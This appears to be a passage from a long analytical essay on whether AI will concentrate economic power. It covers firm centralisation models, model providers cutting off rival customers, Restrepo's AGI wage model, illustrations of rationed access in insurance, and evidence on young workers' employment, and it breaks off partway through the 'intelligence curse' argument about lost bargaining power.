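Economists have a more developed theory of why AI might favour large companies. It starts from a 1945 essay in which Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is local and constantly changing, such as which truck is about to return half empty or which customer always wants peppermint ice cream. The people who have this knowledge often can't write it down, and no planner could absorb it all if they did. Hayek concluded that these people should make the decisions themselves.

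*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI weakens both parts of this argument. AI can use sales records, conversations and sensor data to extract knowledge that once existed only in people's heads, and it can process far more of that knowledge than a human manager can. Workflow automation speeds up the extraction. When an insurer automates its claims processing, much of what its clerks knew becomes data and instructions that headquarters can copy to every branch.

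Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things a contract can't specify, such as learning the tastes of the neighbourhood. Managers who own their cafés try harder, because they keep some of the value even if they fall out with headquarters. But headquarters can coordinate the cafés only if it controls them. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that value, before any gain from joint direction, that a manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

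λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could realise 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. This threshold applies only if headquarters can acquire the manager's local knowledge. If it can't, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café, and local ownership is better.

A second version of the model adds Hayek's other point, the limit on what one mind can process. With *N* equally productive cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, central ownership is certain to be better if

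λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If the headquarters of a chain of 100 cafés with the same α of 20% could follow ten of them, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by 12. If AI let headquarters follow all 100, a factor of 1.2 would be enough. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds, because the formulas give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

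Retailers were moving this way long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its computers were generating orders to restock each store. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which companies that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

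The theory predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, but it has little to do with who has the best model. If every chain can buy a model good enough to run its stores, all of them can centralise and still compete with one another, while independent shops lose out to the chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI can also give local businesses knowledge that was once held centrally. An independent café owner with a cheap model might get the demand forecasts and purchasing advice that only a chain's head office used to have. They expect centralisation to win where decisions at different sites strongly affect one another.

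### Larger pools of capital

Large companies also have an advantage in paying for automation. The Wealth Advisor's *History suggest AI reshaping companies may favor largest and most established* reports an argument from Goldman Sachs that AI costs a lot to introduce and relatively little to use afterwards, so a company with more revenue can spread the initial cost more thinly. Suppose automating a workflow costs $20 million and saves 4% of a company's costs. A company with costs of $5 billion saves $200 million a year and recovers its money in five weeks. One with costs of $50 million saves $2 million a year and needs ten years, by which time it will have had to replace the system.

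Free access to the best model would not remove this difference, because most of the $20 million goes on connecting the model to old databases, reorganising the work and checking the results. A software company can reduce the difference by building one system and selling it to hundreds of small firms. Those firms then depend on the software company, which may be able to charge them most of what they save.

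Another version of the argument is that AI makes it easier to turn money into work. A company that wants to double its research by hiring must find, train and manage the people, and the second thousand researchers may be less useful than the first. With AI, it can rent twice as much compute. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, one that can grow as fast as its owner can pay for it. If the extra agents are useful, the company with the most capital gets the most work done, earns the most and can buy still more compute the following year. In the extreme case, investors would do best to combine their money in a few enormous companies.

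Spending is already concentrated in a few companies. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together expect to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that established technology companies can use their control of compute, data, models and distribution to decide which other companies succeed.

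Spending more has not reliably produced the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI built the strongest public models of 2026 while renting much of their compute from larger companies, and Oracle is spending heavily without making a leading model. Extra compute is also less valuable where something else limits progress, as clinical trials do in drug research.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

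A company that builds its product on another company's model can lose access to it. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to the coding-tool company Cursor, which Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought. The supply was to end on November 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI's Codex competes with Cursor, and SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.

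OpenAI gave a different reason. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), which quotes Reuters, the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) notes that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also been at odds for years, and that Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier in the year.

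In January, Anthropic cut off xAI's staff, who had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up their work, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Tony Wu, one of xAI's founders, told staff that Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. In 2025, Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. That same year, it gave the coding company Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its capacity, at a time when OpenAI was reported to be considering buying Windsurf.

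These companies refused to sell to particular rivals while still selling to everyone else, so a company can shut out a competitor without limiting sales to a short list of approved users. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. In 2023, that would have affected few companies besides other AI developers. Anthropic now sells software for several industries and has bought a drug-discovery company, so the clause could affect many more of its customers if Anthropic chose to enforce it.

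*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) compares AI developers to internet providers that blocked rival phone and video services, and to Amazon, which sells its own goods next to those of the merchants who depend on its site. Even without cutting a customer off, a developer could give its own application faster answers, lower prices or earlier access, and the customer might never find out. Nine out of ten companies in the startup incubator Y Combinator's summer 2025 group had built their businesses around AI, and nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

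None of the companies that lost access went out of business because of it. Windsurf recommended Google's Gemini to its users and got Claude back for paying customers within weeks. Wu expected xAI to become less productive but wrote that the block "really forces us to develop our own coding products and models", according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*. By July, Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. A cut-off is far more dangerous to a company with no comparable supplier and no rich owner to pay for a model of its own.

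### Why the leaders might not win

To win a whole market, a company with the best model would have to stay ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each lead on different tests, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind. An insurer that got a better model two months before its competitors could offer lower premiums, but most of the competitors' customers have annual policies that would not come up for renewal in that time. By the time many of them could switch, the other insurers would have models at least as good as the one that made the lower premiums possible.

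Buyers also protect themselves by using several suppliers. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from different developers, so a developer that raised its prices would lose business to the others within days. When Anthropic stopped people from using its cheap subscriptions through OpenCode, an independent coding tool, OpenCode's creator said the company would work with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode instead.

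Cheap AI makes it easier to start a business. The investment firm Wellington argues that AI reduces the advantages of scale in knowledge work, because a small company can get research, accounting and legal drafting that once required whole departments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote Altman's prediction of one-person companies worth a billion dollars. If a few people with rented agents can do what an established firm does with thousands of staff, a firm that tries to charge high prices will quickly attract new competitors. Consumers may also get agents that compare every offer and detect misleading ones, which would make it harder for sellers to profit from customers' inertia.

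Even the supply of chips may become less concentrated. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are developing their own AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's and AMD's. That should limit what Nvidia can charge, although it mostly moves market power from one very large company to three others.

In many industries, mental work is a small part of the cost. Suppose one company's model cuts the cost of mental work by 60%, and its competitor's slightly weaker model cuts it by 50%. The table shows how this would change the costs of two law firms and two builders, each starting at 100, using invented figures for the share of costs that goes to mental work.

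| | Law firms | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs that goes on mental work | 80% | 15% |
| Remaining costs with the weaker model | 60 | 92.5 |
| Remaining costs with the stronger model | 52 | 91 |
| Cost advantage of the stronger model | 13% | 1.6% |

A law firm that can charge 13% less than its rivals may win a large part of the market, but one late delivery of concrete could wipe out a builder's 1.6% advantage. That builder and its rival each gain far more from having any model at all than the builder gains from having the better one. Capable robots would make a better model more valuable to builders, since much more of their costs would then depend on AI.

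The law slows companies with the best models even where the work is entirely mental. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect rules in finance, health and transport to keep requiring human oversight, and professional licences to keep some decisions with doctors, engineers and pilots. A company with an excellent medical model still needs a licensed doctor in each place where it treats patients. Many people also want a human judge or therapist, however good the alternative. AI systems trained on past data may also handle rare cases badly, and in medicine those are the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

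Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these obstacles to shrink as AI improves. Their chapter assumes AGI, which would leave few rare cases that only a person can handle. But the laws would remain until the legislature changed them, and a company that had automated a whole profession would have many opponents there.

Competition among AI developers doesn't guarantee competition among their customers either. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) notes that the internet's open standards let anyone start a website, but a few companies then built closed businesses on top of them. Open-weight models could similarly give everyone the same starting point, while one company in each industry wins through its data, distribution or brand. Prices can also stay high without a single winner. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above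 the competitive level without any agreement between sellers.

### What the concentration figures measure

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every seller's market share. With shares written as fractions, a monopoly has an index of 1 and four equal companies have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one company has 70% and three have 10% each, the index is 0.52. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the index rises when a leader takes customers from small rivals.

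Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) calculated it for open models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. To exclude old models that software downloads automatically, they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

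The index started at roughly 0.3 to 0.6 in 2021, depending on whether it compares developers or countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, and thousands of hobbyists began adapting it and sharing the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty grew from about 20% to more than half, and the index fell steeply. It began to rise again in 2025, as two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, accounted for 14% of the past year's downloads.

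Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology spreads power widely and the leaders of the next one concentrate it again, but five years is too short to establish that. Downloads are also a poor guide to economic power, because a student may never run a model that a company uses to serve a million customers, and each counts as one download. The developers at the top earn nothing from a download. Longpre and colleagues cite other work in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to run. Those figures date from 2025, before this year's strong open-weight models, so the closed models' share may have fallen since.

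Compute is even more concentrated. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies control two-thirds of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

These numbers describe the market for AI, but the scenario is about the markets where companies use AI, such as insurance, law and retail. The figures for those markets mostly describe an older trend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. In the private sector as a whole, the share of the four largest companies in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

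Most of that happened before companies had language models. It fits the theory that better information technology favours large firms, but mergers, cheap imports and weak enforcement of competition law could also have contributed. To find out whether AI is adding to the trend, economists would need to compare industries that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late, and see whether the leaders' share grew faster among the early adopters.

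### A crash could also concentrate the industry

The argument so far assumes that the leading companies prosper, but they might have spent too much. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads overbuilt in the nineteenth century, and many went bankrupt after the panic of 1873. The lines stayed in use, but fewer companies owned them.

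An AI crash could follow a similar course. An AI company that has promised to buy far more compute than its current sales can pay for needs its revenue to keep growing. If growth stopped, investors might refuse to lend it more. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, so they could survive the same slump and buy the failed company's data centres, staff and models cheaply. The companies with the most cash would win, whether or not they had the best model.

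A crash could also help newcomers, because owners of surplus data centres would rent out compute at low prices. But Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time, whether the infrastructure owners stay profitable or consolidate after a bust. Chips also lose value much faster than railway track, so cheap capacity would not stay useful for long.

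It makes an exception for open-weight models. Creditors can seize a bankrupt developer's data centre, but they can't take back a model that thousands of companies have already downloaded, and other developers could build on it. After a crash, though, few companies besides the largest might be able to afford to train its successor.

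## What would happen to jobs, wages and labour's share of income?

AI can reduce workers' income even if no company wins a whole market. For example, if insurers all use the same AI model, they all need fewer claims clerks. In one long-run economic model, people still earn wages after AI can do all their work, but those wages are a shrinking share of a growing economy. So far, employers seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but there is no sign of general job losses. Narrow access to the best AI models might slow job losses while sending more of the income to whoever has those models.

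### Wages in an economy with AGI

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to it in an economy that develops AGI and keeps adding compute. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

The model starts with a single kind of work, such as processing insurance claims. Let *L* be the hours people spend on it, *Q* the compute used for it, and α the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. The total amount of work done is

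*X* = *L* + *Q*/α.

If α is 10, then 50 units of compute do as much as five hours of human work. If AI can't do the work at all, α is infinite and compute adds nothing. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, although it may still be so large that automating isn't worthwhile.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't grow indefinitely without more bottleneck work, unless the value of that work rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges and possibly academic economists.

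In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose it did everything except deliver food. As compute grew, the economy would produce more of everything else while the number of deliveries stayed the same. Each delivery would eventually become so valuable that it would be worth using compute for deliveries too, though people might still deliver food alongside the machines. Supplementary work can stay entirely human, because the compute needed to do it may be more valuable elsewhere.

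This conflicts with a common reassurance based on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. By that reasoning, people would specialise in whatever AI does relatively badly. Restrepo replies that when one trading partner is far larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. People can still trade with the AI economy, but the cost of compute determines what their work is worth.

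Once AI does some of all the bottleneck work, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output *Y* becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + α₁*H*₁ + α₂*H*₂ + …).

Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy and *A* is the output gained from one more unit of it. *H*₁ is the hours available from workers with a particular skill, and α₁ is the compute needed to replace an hour of the hardest work they can do. Supplementary work left to people adds another term, which is always smaller than the cost of doing that work with compute.

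Output is now linear in compute and labour, meaning that each adds a fixed amount whatever the quantity of the other. In today's economy, machines usually make workers more productive, so more machines tend to raise wages. In this equation, more compute doesn't make an hour of human work any more valuable. The wage is

*w* = *A* × α,

and people whose work is supplementary and not automated earn somewhat less than this.

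Suppose α is 10 for a claims clerk and a unit of compute produces $2 of output. The clerk earns $20 an hour. To see what happens to the labour share, suppose also that the economy's only workers are a million such clerks.

| Units of compute used per hour | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $40 million | $20 | 50% |
| 90 million | $200 million | $20 | 10% |
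| 990 million | $2 billion | $20 | 1% |

Together, the clerks earn $20 million an hour in every row of the table, while the income of the computers' owners grows from $20 million in the first row to almost $2 billion in the last.

Today's economy is a long way from this point. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. On those estimates, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. Restrepo's figure for computers is about a thousand times their capacity in 2007, which implies tenfold growth every six years. At that pace, computers would need roughly 23 to 41 years to match humanity. The comparison is very rough, because an AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

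Wages could also rise if AI improved technology in general. In an extended version of the model, AI does scientific research. If compute grows at a rate *g*, technology improves at *g*/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and output grows at *g* + *g*/β. The equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If compute grew by 10% a year and β were 2, wages would rise by 5% a year and output by 15%. A clerk's pay would double about every 14 years, even as the labour share fell towards zero. But this assumes that every employer can use the new technology. A company that kept its discoveries to itself could capture most of the gain.

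Some people may prefer a nurse or therapist because that person is human. Restrepo treats this preference as a matter of cost that a large enough α can represent, because a patient who refused an ordinary chatbot might accept a system as good as the world's best therapists and available at any hour. If that is wrong, and people will pay more and more for human care as they get richer, care is a bottleneck that nobody can automate, and carers' wages would keep rising.

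### Who loses on the way there?

Restrepo also shows that total wages can't be lower with AGI than before it, as long as markets are competitive and compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. Competitive markets already allocate workers so that no such move could raise total output, so these workers must add at least that much to output, and earn at least that much, in the economy with AGI.

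This argument applies to workers as a whole, so one occupation can still lose badly while another gains. It also weakens if workers have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both, which would limit the harm to workers.

How smoothly wages adjust depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move. If compute is plentiful but the algorithm doesn't exist yet, wages change suddenly once it does. Suppose claims clerks earn $30 an hour because AI can't yet settle disputed claims, and the compute for an hour of their work would cost $20. Once AI can settle those claims, the clerks' wage drops to $20. Workers in jobs that AI still can't do may meanwhile earn unusually high pay, so inequality among workers could rise sharply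 before everyone's wage depends on the cost of compute.

The model assumes perfect competition. Every firm can use the same AI with the same α, and compute sells for what it adds to output, so nobody earns rent from controlling the best AI. Most income goes to the owners of compute, but the model doesn't specify who they are. Wages and the labour share would be the same whether one family owned all the data centres or everyone owned an equal share, but most people would be far richer with equal ownership.

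### What would rationing change?

In the scenario where a few companies keep the best AI, we no longer assume that everyone can use it. In a hypothetical example, a country's insurers employ 5,000 claims clerks, who each work 2,000 hours a year for $30 an hour. A new model can do an hour of their work for $3, including chip costs. The clerks would rather leave for other jobs than take a pay cut, and competition makes the insurers pass on their savings to customers.

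If developers compete and sell the model at its cost of $3 an hour, no insurer will pay a clerk more than that, and all 5,000 clerks leave. A monopolist that charges $20 makes a profit of $17 an hour and raises the most an insurer will pay a clerk to $20. A clerk willing to work for $20 could then stay, but in this example they all leave.

Now suppose the developer sells the model to nobody and uses it only in its own insurance company, which has a fifth of the market. The company replaces its 1,000 clerks with the model and cuts its prices by $5 for each hour of claims work. Customers switch to it until it has half the market. Its rivals still employ people at $30 an hour, but they have lost three-eighths of their customers and need 1,500 fewer clerks.

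| How the developer uses the model | Clerks who lose their jobs | Developer's yearly gain | Customers' yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells it at cost, $3 an hour | 5,000 | $0 | $270 million |
| Sells it as a monopolist, $20 an hour | 5,000 | $170 million | $100 million |
| Uses it only in its own insurer | 2,500 | $110 million | $25 million |

Under private use, half of the clerks keep their jobs, at least for a while, and the developer gets about four-fifths of the gain. Narrow access may therefore slow job losses while concentrating income. If the developer's insurer later took the whole market at the same prices, all the clerks would lose their jobs and the developer would gain $220 million a year. Before then, a rival could match the price cut by lowering the remaining clerks' pay from $30 to $25.

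Under private use, 2,500 clerks lose their jobs. Of these, 1,500 lose them because their employers, which didn't have the model, lost customers. A researcher who looked for job losses only at companies using AI would count the other 1,000.

A monopolist can charge $20 an hour only if nothing else does the job. If an open-weight model could process claims for $5 an hour, the price would fall towards $5, and so would the cap on the wage. Rationing the best model therefore protects wages only in work that weaker models can't do. A high price also doesn't prove there is a monopoly. If the chips could earn $20 an hour doing AI research, using them for claims would mean giving up that income, so even competing developers would charge $20.

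Delaying a model's release can also make the eventual fall in wages more abrupt. Clerks might earn $30 an hour for two years while a developer kept its model private, then have their wages capped at $3 an hour on the day it went on sale. Much the same happens to programmers in the scenario *AI 2027*.

### Missing jobs

American white-collar employment has fallen behind its old trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the labour-market research group Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

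The report finds that these workers are missing because employers never hired them, not because employers laid them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure also depends on how well growth before 2020 predicts growth afterward, since a slowdown from any cause counts as missing jobs. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It started with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

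### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The findings first appeared in August 2025 and now extend to June 2026. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, using ratings produced with GPT-4.

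Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). With data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

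Most of the change comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations haven't been leaving or losing their jobs faster than others. This fits the Burning Glass finding, and it means people who already have jobs may notice little while graduates find it harder to get their first one.

The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% amounts to less than half a percent of all jobs in the sample. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

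Several results point towards AI as a cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they account for interest rates or remote work. It also varies with how people use AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where records of requests to Claude show a high share that hand over a whole task. Where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work, there was no similar decline, and employment of workers over 40 tended to rise.

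Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through experience. A new accountant, for example, knows the rules but has seen few real accounts. If employers automate the routine work that used to justify hiring beginners, they may train too few of them and later run short of experienced accountants.

But accounting for education shrinks the estimate considerably. In a longer sample that starts in 2018, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference is 9 points and only weakly significant. Either number could be closer to the truth. Accounting for education hides part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, but leaving it out exaggerates the effect if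 graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The pattern is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, small enough that it could be due to chance. ADP's clients include too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops to represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the study, attributes the difference between the two datasets mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

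A further problem is that employment in exposed occupations began to decline relative to other occupations before ChatGPT existed, after doing unusually well early in the pandemic. By November 2022, it was back to about its earlier relative position, and it has since fallen roughly 17 points below that. The end of a pandemic boom may explain the start of the decline, but it can't easily explain why the decline continued for another three and a half years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier part probably had other causes.

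By the dashboard's October update, the losses among young workers in exposed occupations had deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34. The number of young software developers and customer service workers had fallen, while the number of young home health aides had grown. Women are more exposed than men. About 65% of the young women in the sample worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about half of the young men.

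### Pay has changed less than hiring

In Restrepo's model, wages fall when AI becomes able to do a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of this. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay has grown slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this is true for workers of all ages. Starting pay for young people in exposed jobs shows no clear relationship with AI.

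Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may first respond to cheaper AI by hiring fewer people. The data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, so a fall in those would not show up.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accountancy, law, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared how earnings and hours had changed since ChatGPT appeared for chatbot users and similar non-users. The average difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction.

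This held even for people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other work tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Chatbots may not have caused these differences, because ambitious people may be more likely to try a new tool and to look for a better job.

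Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as the American study, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. Workplaces that encouraged their use showed no difference in total employment, hiring or departures, even among young workers. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline. The results also show no sign that firms with AI were taking business, and therefore jobs, from firms without it, as the developer's insurer does in the illustration.

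The Danish data end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. Today's agents can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a study of 2026 could find something different. Comparing adopters with other firms will also miss the decline in hiring if all employers take on fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out.

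Other studies also disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) contrasts work by Johnston and Makridis, who link AI to higher employment in whole sectors, with work by Tucker, who finds that exposed industries hired fewer young people after ChatGPT's release. Part of that decline may have begun before the release. The two results are compatible if AI helps an industry grow while its employers hire fewer beginners.

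None of these studies tests the effect of unequal access. They compare exposed occupations with others, or firms that use AI with firms that don't. The Danish firms that hadn't adopted chatbots, for example, could have done so at any time. To measure the effect of rationing, researchers would need to compare workers whose employers had a stronger model with similar workers whose employers had a weaker one.

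### How much faster could the economy grow?

The long-run effect on workers depends on how far and how quickly AI replaces people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never fully replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do the work themselves, including research, and their owners can add more systems whenever they have the computing power to run them.

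Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs, in which the difference reached several orders of magnitude, pulled up these averages. The median difference was 2.6 points a year, which over 20 years would make an economy about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, because Agent World had inefficient agents and too little compute.

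The two most important inputs were how much compute it takes to run an agent and how much the economy invests in compute. They closely resemble α and *Q* in Restrepo's model, so both models depend on much the same unknowns. Sytsma's model leaves out transition costs and the distribution of the gains, and it assumes that the agents are safe. Sytsma estimates that giving up Agent World would make economic sense only if the benefits missing from the model, such as safety or a fairer distribution, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP.

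A larger economy doesn't guarantee more income for workers. If labour's share of income in Tool World were 60%, workers in Agent World would earn the same total with a 17% share of an economy 3.6 times as large, or a 35% share of one 1.7 times as large. In Restrepo's model the share goes to zero, so workers who depended on wages could end up worse off than in Tool World, even though they would earn at least as much as before AGI.

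### The case for slow adoption

Many people expect neither future by 2045. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Companies likewise have to reorganise work before AI saves them much money, and they have good reason to move slowly where a mistake could hurt someone.

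The Danish results fit this view well. Even where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided the chatbots and trained their staff, 93% of workers had tried one but only 28% used one every day, and 19% saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this period to the early years of computers, when companies invested heavily in equipment and training long before the results appeared in productivity figures.

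The electricity comparison may be too reassuring for office work. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the plant, but an insurer already has computers and can rent a new model the day it goes on sale. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as connecting old databases. The shortfall in young people's jobs grew from 15% to 19% in less than a year. If AI is the main cause, part of the labour market is already changing faster than we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

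Slow adoption would make a short access gap matter less to most workers. If insurers need ten years to reorganise around AI, a two-month delay in public access to the best model hardly changes a clerk's prospects. But this applies mainly to existing companies with old systems and habits. A developer that started its own insurer could design it around its private model, with no clerks to retrain or dismiss. The new insurer would still need licences and customers, which would give clerks at other insurers some time, but their employers' slowness to adopt AI would no longer protect them.

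## Why might this be a catastrophe and not only more inequality?

A country with extreme inequality can still tax its richest people, break up companies and elect a new government. Concentrated control of AI would be a catastrophe if it permanently removed these remedies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't establish that this would happen. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

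There are two arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe and not only more inequality. The leverage argument is that most people would lose their bargaining power because nobody would need their work, even if everyone could buy the same AI. The exclusive-access argument is that a few people could have AI so much stronger than everyone else's that nobody could restrain them, even if most people still had jobs.

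### The leverage argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) make similar versions of this argument:

1. Rulers and owners look after ordinary people largely because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI and robots will be able to do nearly all of that work better or more cheaply.
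3. Rulers and owners will then have much less reason to look after people, and competition will punish those who do it anyway.
4. So most people will lose their influence, and perhaps their living.
5. People without money or influence can't reverse the change, so it will last.

Governments built schools partly because they wanted productive workers, and extended political rights partly because they wanted motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Companies also provide benefits to people whose work they need. Drago and Laine give the example of technology firms that do their programmers' laundry, which brings in no revenue but may keep a programmer from leaving.

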